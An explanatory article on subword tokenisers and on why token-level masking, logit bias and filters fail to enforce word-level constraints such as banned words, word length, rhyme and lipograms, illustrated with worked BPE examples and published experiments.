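# Subword tokenisation and word-level constraints on language-model output

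## Word-level constraints and how a language model chooses its next token

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time. A token is one unit from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary, and may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. People who want to control the output usually think in words. They ask for a text that never mentions a competitor, uses only two-syllable words, or avoids the letter e. Rules like these are called word-level constraints. Software that enforces them while the model is writing has to act on tokens, because the model can only choose between tokens.

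A small test from 2024 shows what can go wrong. OpenAI lets developers raise or lower the score of any token through a setting named logit bias. On the company's developer forum, a user named xiao.lu started a thread about trouble with this setting in the model GPT-4o mini, and another participant replied with an experiment on the larger GPT-4o. The participant asked the model to say "Hello World" and put the strongest penalty on the two tokens that make up the phrase. The model answered with "hello, world!", which consists of four other tokens. The participant penalised those four as well and asked again. "Hello World" came back with its capitals, this time inside asterisks, quotation marks and extra spaces. (The participant's list of tokens for this last answer includes one of the banned tokens. The list therefore probably comes from running the finished text back through the tokeniser,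 and the tokens that the model really chose are unknown.)

OpenAI's current help page for the setting gives an example that bans "time" both with and without a space in front. In a note below the example, OpenAI warns that the word can still appear with different capitalisation or as another sequence of tokens, but does not present this as a fault.

### One step of generation

Before the model processes a text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. Frequent words tend to have their own entry, while rarer ones are split into pieces. Even a frequent word can have several entries. In the tokeniser that xiao.lu identified for GPT-4o mini, "online" is number 34978, the same letters with a space in front are number 2296, "Online" is 18649, and "Online" with a space in front is 6910. A reader would call all of these the same word, but nothing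 in the numbers marks them as related.

The model uses the sequence of numbers to compute one raw score, or logit, for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. *Utilities for Generation*, Hugging Face's documentation for its widely used library for running language models, defines logits as the scores for each vocabulary token before softmax, with a new set at each generation step. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, computes 50,257 logits at each step.

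Softmax is the function that turns the logits into probabilities. If z(t) is the logit of token t, then

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over all V tokens u. The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them add up to one. It follows that no token with a finite logit ever has a probability of exactly zero, however absurd it would be at that point in the text.

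The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. It stops when the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. Developers can adjust the draw. In vLLM, a common program for serving language models, a "temperature" setting makes the choice more or less random, and at zero the software takes the token with the highest score. Other settings limit the draw to the most probable tokens.

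At no point in this loop does the model pick a word. A word exists only once the tokens that spell it stand in a row and something after them, such as a space or a full stop, shows that it has ended. Anyone who wants the probability of a word has to reconstruct it from the probabilities of tokens. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, did so for one-word answers with this sum:

P(word) = Σ P(tokens of variant v) × P(the word ends there, given those tokens).

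The variants v are the word as given, in lower case, capitalised and in upper case, each with and without a leading space. For a variant of several tokens, the first factor is the product of their probabilities. The second factor is the chance that the next token does not begin with a letter or a digit, which keeps "Parisian" from counting as "Paris". The sum still leaves out any token sequence that spells a variant but is not the one the tokeniser would produce for it.

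### Masking a token

To forbid a token outright, the software sets its logit to minus infinity before applying softmax. This is masking. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the token's probability becomes zero, and its term also disappears from the sum in the denominator. If m is the total probability that the masked tokens had before, each permitted token t now has the probability

p'(t) = p(t) / (1 − m).

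After masking, the permitted tokens absorb the masked tokens' probability and stay in the same proportions to each other. A token ban applies such a mask at every step, whatever the context. OpenAI's penalty of −100 is finite, but it multiplies a token's odds by exp(−100), roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which in practice has the same effect as an infinite penalty.

This example assumes that only five tokens have a real chance of following the opening "Once upon a". The logits below are invented, and each token begins with a space.

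| Token | Logit | Probability | Probability after masking "time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| time | 5 | 82.6% | 0% |
| midnight | 3 | 11.2% | 64.4% |
| Time | 2 | 4.1% | 23.7% |
| ti | 1 | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| hill | 0 | 0.6% | 3.2% |

Here m is 0.826, so the mask divides every remaining probability by 0.174, which multiplies it by about 5.8. The ban always blocks the token, but it is much less effective at blocking the word. The probability of "Time" with a capital rises from one in 24 to almost one in four. The fragment "ti" also becomes more likely, and the model may continue it with "me" or write "tiger" instead. The multiplier grows with m, so the more likely the model was to use a word, the more the mask boosts the other ways of writing it.

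Serving software offers several versions of this operation. vLLM accepts a bias between −100 and 100 for each token, as OpenAI does, and it can also keep the scores of a list of allowed tokens and discard the rest. A third option, `bad_words`, takes words as input but still compares tokens. According to the documentation, it blocks only the last token of a word's token sequence, and only when that token would complete the sequence.

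### The rules people want and who wants them

Businesses mostly want to keep certain words out of a model's output. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that blocks profanity, competitors' names and product names for models on Amazon's cloud service. A customer can list up to 10,000 entries of up to three words each. The filter checks prompts and answers for exact matches, and it can replace an answer that contains one with a fixed message. The case xiao.lu brought to the forum was similar. The developer's application summarised customer-service chats, the summaries could not include the word "online", and the full list of banned words was too long to maintain in the prompt. With the word's tokens banned, GPT-4o mini wrote "онлайн", the Russian for "online", in the middle of an English sentence.

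In translation, the rule is often a requirement to use a particular term. A bank or a software company wants each technical term translated the same way in every document, so it supplies a glossary. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov et al., 2025) reports on a competition devoted to this problem, with 20 systems from 13 teams in its first track. Supplying the proper terms improved the translations as a whole as well as the accuracy of the terms themselves. House style combines requirements with prohibitions, as when an editor prescribes one spelling and prohibits another.

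Length rules apply to form fields and interface text, where space is limited. Poets and word-game players have the most unusual requirements. Roush, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Most Language Models can be Poets too*, built a writing assistant for them whose 21 filters include ones for letters, syllables, metre, rhyme and partial anagrams. The users they have in mind include admirers of the Oulipo, a group of writers who have worked under self-imposed rules since the 1960s.

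These rules differ a good deal in what a program must know in order to check them:

| Constraint | Example | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Banned word | Never write "online" | The finished word, in all its variants |
| Required word | Include "solar" and "wind" | The whole text |
| Banned letter | No e anywhere | Spelling only |
| Word length | No word above eight letters | Where each word begins and ends |
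| Text length | Exactly ten words | A count of finished words |
| Syllables, metre, rhyme | Only words of two syllables | Pronunciation, e.g. from a dictionary |
| House style | No form of the verb "to be" | A list of all the forms |
| Terminology | One fixed rendering per term | The source text and a glossary |

A ban on a letter is easy to enforce. A text is free of the letter e if and only if all its tokens are, so masking every token that contains an e enforces the rule exactly. Word length and syllable count are harder because a single token may not determine them. The token "ti" has two letters, but the word it begins may have four or fourteen, and its pronunciation depends on what follows.

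### Hard constraints and requests in the prompt

A user can write a rule into the prompt as a request. The request affects the logits only through the model's ordinary processing of the prompt, and tokens that break the rule remain available. A hard constraint is one that software enforces during generation, by masking tokens or by deleting text that breaks the rule and sampling again. Roush and colleagues use "hard" differently, for any concrete requirement as opposed to a matter of style. In their sense, "exactly eight words" is a hard constraint even if it appears only in the prompt.

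How well a language model follows a rule in its prompt depends heavily on the rule. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with rules in the prompt and checked the answers with deterministic programs. Given a single rule, the models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time and included required words equally often. They kept all words within a given range of lengths in 82% of cases, but avoided a forbidden letter in only 47%. The forbidden letters were of middling frequency, so the models would presumably have done worse with a ban on "e". Part of the low score for letters comes from models that declined the task and used the forbidden letter in explaining why. The models also did much worse when given several rules. With eight at once, they met each individual rule about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7%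 of the time.

The 98% success rate for banned words comes from short essays, where a writer can do without almost any particular word. Rana tested prompts where the banned word was the natural answer, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. Each of the 2,500 prompts called for a one-word answer. The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when its probability of giving the banned word without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or more. These figures come from a single model, and larger ones may well do better, but the pattern matters for anyone with a list of banned words, because the words on such lists are often the ones the subject calls for.

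Whether a model meets a word count also depends on how the instruction is worded. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models complied 49.5% of the time when told "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% of the time when told "Avoid using any number of words other than N", which means the same thing.

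*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the two approaches using the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using certain related words. The study used 194 Italian cards and banned the related words first through the prompt and then through masking. The small model Gemma 3 4B gave valid descriptions for 91.2% of the cards with the prompt and 98.5% with masking. Without its reasoning mode, gpt-oss-20b scored 72.2% with the prompt and 82.5% with masking. With reasoning switched on, it did better with the prompt (97.4%) than with masking (92.3%). This last result is weak evidence against masking itself, because almost all the remaining failures under masking were descriptions that gave away the target word, which the mask did not cover.

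The study also shows that a reliable ban can block harmless words. To catch every form of a forbidden word, Candussio and colleagues masked any token that was the beginning of one of its stems, and any token that began with such a stem, which sometimes removed harmless words too. Blocking words that the rule allows is called over-blocking, and letting a forbidden word through, as in the "Hello World" test, is called under-blocking. Translation systems face a related trade-off. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) contrasts methods that enforce terms during translation, which satisfy most of the constraints but are slow and sometimes spoil the sentence, with methods that teach the terms in training, which do not guarantee that the system will use them.

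Hard enforcement is therefore worth having if it can act on words. Rules about words fail when software applies them to tokens, and Roush and colleagues pointed to the reason when they conceded that their filters assume a model writes each word in a single step. They also urged researchers not to abandon tokenisers that work in whole words, which raises the question of whether a whole-word vocabulary would be a workable remedy.

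## How subword tokenisers split words

Neural translation systems of the mid-2010s had vocabularies of whole words, usually 30,000 to 50,000. They had to look up any word missing from the vocabulary in a separate dictionary or copy it unchanged from the source text. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) proposed building such words from smaller units. Their program is called a subword tokeniser because it splits words into these units, and most language models today use a descendant of it.

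### Byte-pair encoding

The program adapts byte-pair encoding (BPE), an algorithm that Philip Gage published in 1994 for compressing data. In the training stage, it builds a vocabulary from a sample of text:

1. Write every word as a row of single characters, followed by a marker for the end of the word (shown here as a dot, ·).
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, add the symbol to the vocabulary and record the merge.
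4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary has V entries.

The code in Sennrich and colleagues' paper runs on four sample words: "low" (5 times), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). Their ten distinct letters and the marker make 11 starting symbols. In the first count, the pairs "e s", "s t" and "t ·" each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The program breaks the tie by taking the pair it counted first, so it merges "e" and "s" into "es". The merge also changes other counts. The pair "w e" drops from eight occurrences to the two in "lower", because the second "e" in "newest" is now part of "es".

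Ten rounds produce these tokens:

| Merge | New token | Occurrences of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | es | 9 |
| 2 | est | 9 |
| 3 | est· | 9 |
| 4 | lo | 7 |
| 5 | low | 7 |
| 6 | ne | 6 |
| 7 | new | 6 |
| 8 | newest· | 6 |
| 9 | low· | 5 |
| 10 | wi | 3 |

V is now 21, the 11 starting symbols plus ten merges. The frequent words "newest" and "low" are each a single token. "Widest" consists of "wi", "d" and "est·", while "lower", the rarest word in the sample, consists of "low", "e", "r" and the marker. Further merges would eventually join these pieces too, so the choice of V determines which words become single tokens.

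To encode new text, the tokeniser again starts from single characters and applies the recorded merges in the order it learned them. For example, the word "lowest" does not occur in the sample. Merges 1 to 3 turn its last three letters and the marker into "est·", merges 4 and 5 turn its first three letters into "low", and no later merge applies, so the word becomes two tokens.

The order of the merges can produce splits that a reader would not expect. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki) gives the example of "topology" and a tokeniser with five merges, applied in the order t + o, g + y, l + o, p + o and lo + gy. The merges do not run from left to right through the word, and they produce "to", "po" and "logy". BPE also does not look for the longest possible token. GPT-2 has a token "Th", but it splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", as Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025)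 show in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*.

GPT-2 and many later models start from bytes instead of characters. Computers store text in bytes, each of which has 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte, while letters of other scripts take two or more. With a token for every possible byte, the model can write any text, however rare its words or symbols. Some tokenisers that start from characters keep single-byte tokens in reserve for the same purpose, a method called byte fallback.

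### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece is the tokeniser of BERT, a Google model from 2018 that analyses text. It is trained much like BPE, except that it chooses merges by their effect on the likelihood of the training text rather than by raw frequency. Unlike BPE, it encodes a word by taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, then repeating this on the rest until nothing is left.

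Cognetta and Okazaki apply this rule to "bananas" with the vocabulary a, b, n, s, ba, na, ban and bana. The longest entry that matches the start of the word is "bana". The longest that matches the start of the remaining "nas" is "na", which leaves "s", so the split is "bana", "na", "s". Earlier matches never change. If no entry matches the start of the remaining text, WordPiece replaces the entire word with a token for unknown words, as Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*.

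The Unigram method, which Kudo (2018) introduced in *Subword Regularization*, compares whole splits with each other. Every token x in the vocabulary has a probability p(x), and the probability of a split is the product

P(x₁, …, xₘ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₘ).

The tokeniser chooses the split with the highest product. Suppose that single letters have a probability of 1% each, "ed" has 2%, "ton" 0.05% and "tone" 0.02%, and that no other token fits into the word "toned". These figures are invented. There are five possible splits:

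| Split of "toned" | Probability |
|---|---|
| ton + ed | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| tone + d | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ton + e + d | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| t + o + n + ed | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| t + o + n + e + d | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Unigram splits "toned" into "ton" and "ed". With the same vocabulary, WordPiece's rule would split it into "tone" and "d", because "tone" is the longest entry that matches the beginning of the word.

Long words have too many splits to list, so the program uses the Viterbi algorithm, which moves through the word from left to right and stores only the best split of the letters up to each point. At the end of "toned", it compares only a few candidates, such as the best split of "tone" followed by "d" and the best split of "ton" followed by "ed".

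Unigram also builds its vocabulary in the opposite direction from BPE. It starts with a large set of frequent character strings and estimates a probability for each. It then calculates how much worse the vocabulary would fit the training text without each string. It discards the least useful strings (a fifth, for example), but always keeps single characters, and repeats these steps until V strings are left.

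BPE is by far the most common of the three in language models that generate text. Cognetta and Okazaki name GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen as BPE models and BERT as a WordPiece model. Google's T5 and its multilingual version, mT5, use Unigram.

Different models can share a tokeniser. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) counted tokens for a range of recent models and used o200k_base, GPT-4o's BPE tokeniser, for GPT-5.4. Mistral-Large-3, Nemotron-3-Ultra and Apertus, from three different developers, all use Mistral's tokeniser Tekken. Anthropic has not published a tokeniser for Claude Opus 4.8, so outsiders can count its tokens through the company's API but cannot inspect the splits. A new release can also change how text is split. When Anthropic updated its tokeniser for Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the same text could take up to 1.35 times as many tokens (Willison, 2026). A list of token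 numbers to ban is therefore valid only for the tokeniser it was written for.

### Pre-tokenisation

Most tokenisers first cut a text into chunks with a search pattern, a step called pre-tokenisation, and then apply merges within each chunk separately. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes the pattern that GPT-2 introduced and that many models still use. In this pattern, a word chunk is an unbroken run of letters plus the preceding space, if there is one. The sentence "Flights to Paris cost more." becomes "Flights", " to", " Paris", " cost", " more" and ".". No merge can cross a cut, so no token contains both "to" and "Paris", however often the two words occur together. Digits may follow a separate rule. Llama 3.1 cuts numbers into groups of three from the left, according to *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), so "1000000" becomes "100",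 "000" and "0".

Because the space belongs to the chunk, "Paris" and " Paris" are different strings with different tokens. A tokeniser treats the space as a symbol like any other, and P and p as unrelated symbols. Training therefore counts "Paris", " Paris" and " paris" separately, and each gets its own token only if it is frequent enough. In the middle of a sentence, " Paris" is the usual form. "Paris" occurs at the beginning of a text or after an opening bracket or quotation mark, and " paris" is rare in edited English.

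Token numbers roughly indicate these frequencies, since BPE usually numbers tokens in the order it learned them. In GPT-2, " fine" with a space is number 3734 and "fine" without one is number 38125. Guidance's *Token healing*, a documentation page for a library that controls model output, uses this pair to show that most word tokens begin with a space.

If a pre-tokenisation pattern splits a word, more training data cannot rejoin the pieces. Each chunk produces at least one token, so a text cannot have fewer tokens than chunks. In Nepali, most vowels are signs attached to a consonant, and the Unicode standard does not class these signs as letters. GPT-2's pattern accepts only letters as part of a word, so it cuts a Nepali word at every vowel sign. Regmi and colleagues trained two tokenisers that differed only in whether the pattern accepted such signs as part of a word. The tokeniser with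 the old pattern used 4.78 tokens per Nepali word, and the one with the corrected pattern used 1.58. Raising the share of Nepali in the training text from 5% to 95% changed the old pattern's figure by only 1.7% and the corrected pattern's by 33.9%. Among the most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, 63.3% still use a pattern that accepts only letters.

A few recent tokenisers allow merges across spaces. SuperBPE begins training with the usual cuts and drops them once the vocabulary has reached a certain size, so that later tokens can contain several words. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that the model's developers tested SuperBPE and saved about 29% of tokens on English text, but found no matching improvement in the model's performance and kept standard BPE. Such tokens would further complicate banning words, because a single token could contain a banned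 word along with its harmless neighbours.

### Which words end up in pieces

Because merges follow frequency, a tokeniser mostly splits words that are rare in its training text. Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 words from their German data that were not among the 50,000 most frequent, and found 56 compounds, 21 names, six loanwords and five words formed with a transparent prefix or suffix, among others. New product names are also likely to be split. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows the name of the company's tokeniser library, tiktoken, split into "t", "ik" and "token".

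The pieces don't have to be meaningful parts of the word. GPT-2's tokeniser, covered in *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into five tokens that begin with "ant" and "idis", so the first split falls inside the prefix "anti".

Inflection has a similar effect to rarity, because a language with many endings spreads a word's occurrences over many forms, each less frequent than the word as a whole. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, measured the average number of tokens per word for seven BPE tokenisers. The tokeniser of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss averaged 1.3 tokens per word for English, 1.5 for French and 1.7 for German. For Czech and Polish, which inflect heavily, the seven tokenisers averaged between 2.2 and 3.7. Gubler cautions against reading much into comparisons between languages, because a "word" is not the same unit in each.

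Languages with little training text fare worst. Regmi and colleagues ran a number of tokenisers on the same set of sentences in English and Nepali:

| Tokeniser | V | Tokens per English word | Tokens per Nepali word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 1.28 | 10.97 |
| cl100k (GPT-4) | 100,277 | 1.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | 1.24 | 3.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,815 | 1.23 | 4.29 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,665 | 1.26 | 6.57 |
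| o200k (GPT-4o) | 200,019 | 1.23 | 2.32 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,000 | 1.28 | 3.13 |

The English figures hardly differ, although the largest vocabulary is five times the size of the smallest. They overstate how often the tokenisers split English words, since a comma or a full stop adds a token without adding a word. The Nepali figures depend on both the search pattern and the training text. DeepSeek-V3 has a pattern that keeps Nepali words in one chunk but still needs 4.29 tokens per word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to a lack of text in the Nepali script.

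*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares Turkish with Bashkir, a related language spoken in Russia. Both build words by stringing suffixes together. GPT-2's tokeniser splits a Turkish word into an average of 3.58 tokens and a Bashkir word into 7.80, a difference the study attributes to the scarcity of Bashkir text. The two languages also use different scripts, which may contribute to the difference because GPT-2's vocabulary is mainly English.

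### How tokens mark word boundaries

If a tokeniser splits some words and keeps others whole, it needs a way to show which pieces belong together. Three conventions are common. The table applies them to "mark" and "marker" in the middle of a sentence, assuming that "marker" has no token of its own:

| Convention | "mark" | "marker" | When it is clear that "mark" is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-word marker (original BPE for translation) | mark· | mark, er· | Immediately |
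| Continuation mark (WordPiece) | mark | mark, ##er | With the next token |
| Leading space (GPT-style) | " mark" | " mark", "er" | With the next token |

An end-of-word marker distinguishes a token that finishes a word from one with the same letters that does not. In the four-word sample above, "low·" is the complete word and "low" is the beginning of "lower". WordPiece instead puts two hash signs in front of every piece that continues a word. GPT-style tokenisers have no separate marker and include the space before a word in its first token. Both of these conventions show where a word starts, but the same token can be a complete word or the beginning of a longer one.

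Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, show how this affects word probabilities. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron". After the words "I was a", "matron" makes far more sense than "mat". But the probability of "matron" is the probability of " mat" multiplied by that of "ron", so it cannot exceed the probability of " mat". Treating the probability of the token " mat" as that of the word "mat" would therefore always make "mat" at least as likely as "matron". If the probabilities of all words were calculated this way, they could add up to more than one.

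The remedy is to include the probability that the word ends, as Rana's formula does. In *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, Pimentel and Meister (2024) derive this probability from the next set of logits by adding the probabilities of all tokens that begin a new word and the probability that the text ends. This requires no extra computation when the model is going to compute those logits anyway.

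GPT-2's tokens mark where a word starts but not where it ends. A leading space marks the start. A token that begins with a letter and directly follows another letter, such as "ron" after " mat", must be a continuation, so a program can identify it with certainty. But when the model generates " mat", the token does not show whether the word is complete, and a filter can only determine this from the next token. Roush and colleagues complained that most language models do not "signpost" whether they are generating a full word or a subword, but this is only half true of GPT-2, the model in their experiment.

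Roush and colleagues also suggested that a new tokenisation scheme might be needed to provide signposts. The end-of-word marker had provided them since 2015, at least for words followed by a space. Pimentel and Meister point out that several tokenisers with such a marker omit it before punctuation and at the end of a text, because it would imply a space that does not exist. In those positions, only what follows shows that the word has ended. Tokenisers that mark words with a leading space have a similar gap at the beginning of a text, where the first word usually has no space before it.

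### One text, many token sequences

A tokeniser produces one particular split of a word, but the model can usually spell the same word in other ways. A word of n characters has n − 1 gaps between them, and each gap either is or is not a boundary between two tokens. If every substring of the word is in the vocabulary, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible splits. For the word "time" this makes eight:

| Tokens | Splits of "time" |
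|---|---|
| 1 | time |
| 2 | t + ime, ti + me, tim + e |
| 3 | t + i + me, t + im + e, ti + m + e |
| 4 | t + i + m + e |

All eight splits look identical on the screen. A leading space counts as another character and doubles the number to 16, while "online" with its space would have 64. Real vocabularies lack some of the substrings, so the actual number is often smaller. It still grows exponentially with the length of the text, because the number of splits for each word is multiplied by the number for the next.

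A word that BPE stores as a single token can almost always be written with other tokens too, because the vocabulary normally keeps the intermediate results of its merges. In the four-word sample, BPE formed the token "newest·" by joining "new" and "est·", and both remain in the vocabulary. The first part can be written in three ways (new, ne + w, n + e + w) and the second in four (est·, est + ·, es + t + ·, e + s + t + ·). Including the single token, this 21-entry vocabulary allows 13 ways to write "newest", and a ban on the token "newest·" would leave 12 of them available.

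The canonical tokenisation of a text is the one token sequence that the tokeniser itself produces for it. Every other sequence that spells the same text is non-canonical. Vieira and colleagues give a simple test. Let decode(s) be the text that a token sequence s spells, and encode(x) the sequence that the tokeniser produces for a text x. Then s is canonical if and only if

encode(decode(s)) = s.

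For GPT-2, the sequence "th" + "e" is not canonical, because the tokeniser encodes "the" as a single token. "Th" + "ing" is not canonical either. The tokeniser splits "Thing" into "T" + "hing", which is no shorter and looks less natural to a reader of English.

A model normally learns only from canonical sequences, because its training text passes through the tokeniser. (Kudo's method instead trains a translation model on random splits of the same sentences.) Softmax still gives non-canonical sequences some probability, and masking a token makes them more likely.

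Users can also create non-canonical sequences by accident. In Guidance's example, a prompt ends with "This is a" and a space, and the model continues with "fine day." The sequence then contains one token for the space and another for "fine" without a leading space (38125). If the tokeniser had received the whole sentence at once, it would have used the single token " fine" (3734).

Running a finished text back through the tokeniser, as the participant in the "Hello World" experiment probably did, always returns the canonical sequence, whichever tokens the model generated. Finding out how a model got around a token ban therefore requires recording the token numbers during generation.

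## Why filtering tokens is not filtering words

### Constrained Text Generation Studio

Constrained Text Generation Studio (CTGS), the writing assistant that Roush and colleagues built for poets and word-game players, lets the user switch on any combination of 21 filters. Before each token is chosen, the program masks every token in the model's vocabulary that fails any active filter. The user can then pick from a list of the remaining tokens or let the program draw one.

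On the program's GitHub page, *Constrained Text Generation Studio* by Hellisotherpeople, the filters fall into four groups:

| Group | Number | What the filters check |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 10 | Banned or required letters and strings, beginnings and endings, characters in a given position, length |
| Phonetic | 4 | Syllables, metre, rhyme, similar sound |
| Semantic | 2 | Closeness in meaning to a given word, number of letter changes from a given word |
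| Structural | 5 | Palindromes, anagrams, partial anagrams, repeated letters |

The filters for syllables, metre and rhyme use the Carnegie Mellon Pronouncing Dictionary, a list of English words with their pronunciations. The filter for meaning compares each token with a word the user chooses and removes tokens that fall below a similarity threshold.

All 21 filters check each token separately, as if it were a complete word. Roush and colleagues call this assumption naive and often untrue, and say that many of the filters will "absolutely cripple" a model's ability to write rare words. Later versions of the program can lower the probability of a failing token instead of masking it, and can go back and try a different token when no permitted one is left. These changes prevent the model from getting stuck, but the program still checks each token separately.

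### Which rules a token filter can enforce exactly

A token filter is exact for a rule if there is a fixed set A of permitted tokens such that, for every text made of the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ,

the text obeys the rule ⇔ every tᵢ is in A.

The rule then decomposes over tokens. If the software masks every token outside A, the model cannot write any forbidden text but can still write every permitted one. The ban on the letter e decomposes this way, with A as the set of tokens that contain neither "e" nor "E".

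Very few other rules decompose. Because GPT-2 has a token for every byte, it can spell any English text one character at a time. An exact filter must also give the right result for this spelling, where it can only check whether each character is in A. The rule can therefore only be about which characters a text may contain, such as "no e", "no digits" or "no capitals". A rule about how characters combine, including every rule about particular words, does not decompose. Apart from trivial settings, the banned-strings filter is the only one of the 21 filters in CTGS that can be exact for a whole text, and only if each banned string is a single character. If "th" is banned, the tokens "t" and "he" would both pass and together spell "the".

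Even banning one character requires some care outside English. In GPT-2's vocabulary, two consecutive single-byte tokens can spell é, although neither contains the whole letter, so a filter that looks for é inside each token would miss it. Masking the first of the two bytes would prevent this, but the same byte also begins à and ü.

GPT-2's split of "matron" into " mat" and "ron" shows how a token filter fails with other rules. The table is for software that ignores the leading space. CTGS does this only if the user switches the option on. Otherwise, " mat" has a length of four.

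| Rule | " mat" | "ron" | "matron" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No letter e | Passes | Passes | Allowed | Correct |
| Never write "matron" | Passes | Passes | Forbidden | Under-blocking |
| No word above five letters | Passes | Passes | Forbidden | Under-blocking |
| Only words of one syllable | Passes | Passes | Forbidden | Under-blocking |
| Only words of two syllables | Fails | Fails | Allowed | Over-blocking |
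| An "a" in every word | Passes | Fails | Allowed | Over-blocking |
| Only words that rhyme with "patron" | Fails | Fails | Allowed | Over-blocking |

Whether a token filter allows too much or blocks too much depends on the rule. A maximum length lets long words through, because a word over the limit can be split into tokens under it. It does not block short words, since a token is never longer than the word it belongs to. Requiring the letter "a" in every token blocks valid words, because a word needs only one "a", however many tokens it has. It does not let invalid words through, since any word built from such tokens contains an "a". A minimum length also blocks valid words, because a word that is long enough can be made of tokens that are too short.

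Syllable and rhyme filters can wrongly accept or reject a token, because a piece may sound different inside a word. On its own, "mat" rhymes with "cat", but the first syllable of "matron" has the vowel of "mate". If a line of verse has to end in a rhyme for "cat", " mat" passes the filter. If the program then lifts the filter because the rhyme appears complete, the model can continue with "ron", turning the word into "matron". Other fragments, such as the "idis" in GPT-2's split of "antidisestablishmentarianism", have no pronunciation of their own, so a dictionary of words doesn't help with them.

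The structural filters have similar problems. A partial anagram of "listen" can use each letter in "listen" at most once. If a tokeniser splits "tennis" into "ten" and "nis", both tokens pass the filter, but the whole word breaks the rule because it has two n's and "listen" has only one.

Combining filters also combines their errors. Roush and colleagues give an example in which GPT-2 may not use an "e", must use an "a" and must choose tokens longer than three characters, and they expect the output to remain coherent. The word "matron" meets all three conditions, but the model cannot write it with its usual tokens because "ron" is too short and has no "a". Taken literally, these filters also remove the full stop and the comma, so the model could not end a sentence.

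According to Hellisotherpeople, a model under hard filtering will never violate the constraint. This is true of a banned letter, but with a rule about length, syllables or whole words, each token can follow the rule while the words they form break it.

### The Lipogram-e experiment

A lipogram is a text that avoids one or more letters. To test their method, Roush and colleagues assembled Lipogram-e, a dataset of book-length English works without the letter e. It contains the novel *Gadsby* by Ernest Vincent Wright, the English version of Georges Perec's *A Void*, and most of Christian Bök's *Eunoia*. Each chapter of *Eunoia* uses only one vowel, so the dataset omits the chapter that uses e.

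They tested GPT-2-medium, a mid-sized version of GPT-2, in three states: as released, after five epochs of further training on the dataset, and after twenty. An epoch is one pass through the training text. They measured each state with and without a filter that masks every token containing an e:

| GPT-2-medium | Errors without filter | Errors with filter | Perplexity without filter | Perplexity with filter |
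|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 28.2% | 0% | 237.37 | 211.53 |
| 5 epochs | 0.5% | 0% | 78.24 | 77.99 |
| 20 epochs | 0.3% | 0% | 75.58 | 75.10 |

An error is a case where the model ignored the ban. Training on the dataset removed nearly all errors, but some always remained, and a single e spoils a lipogram. Roush and colleagues do not specify whether the percentages refer to tokens, words or something else. If 0.5% means one token in 200 and errors are independent, a 500-token passage has a 92% chance of containing at least one. At 0.3%, the chance is 78%. The filter eliminates these errors.

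The zeros in the table do not show that token filters work for rules in general. Roush and colleagues chose the letter e because violations are easy to detect and the filter function cannot make a mistake. The zeros were also certain in advance, because a text contains no e if none of its tokens contains one. The experiment did not test rules about length, syllables, rhyme or whole words, where token filters can fail.

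The improvement in perplexity also needs some explanation. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. For a text of N tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ)),

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The test text contains no e, so the filter never masks a token that the text needs. If the masked tokens had a total probability of mᵢ at step i, the probability of the correct token rises from p(tᵢ) to p(tᵢ)/(1 − mᵢ). The perplexity with the filter is therefore

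PPL′ = PPL × exp((1/N) × Σ ln(1 − mᵢ)).

The last factor can never be greater than one, so the filter cannot make perplexity worse on such a text. Any model that gives some probability to tokens with an e will improve, including one that writes badly. Roush and colleagues describe the results as strictly better performance. That is accurate for this measure, but the gain largely follows from the rescaling and says little about the quality of the text that a filtered model writes. (They also observed that heavy filtering can push a model into gibberish or repetition.)

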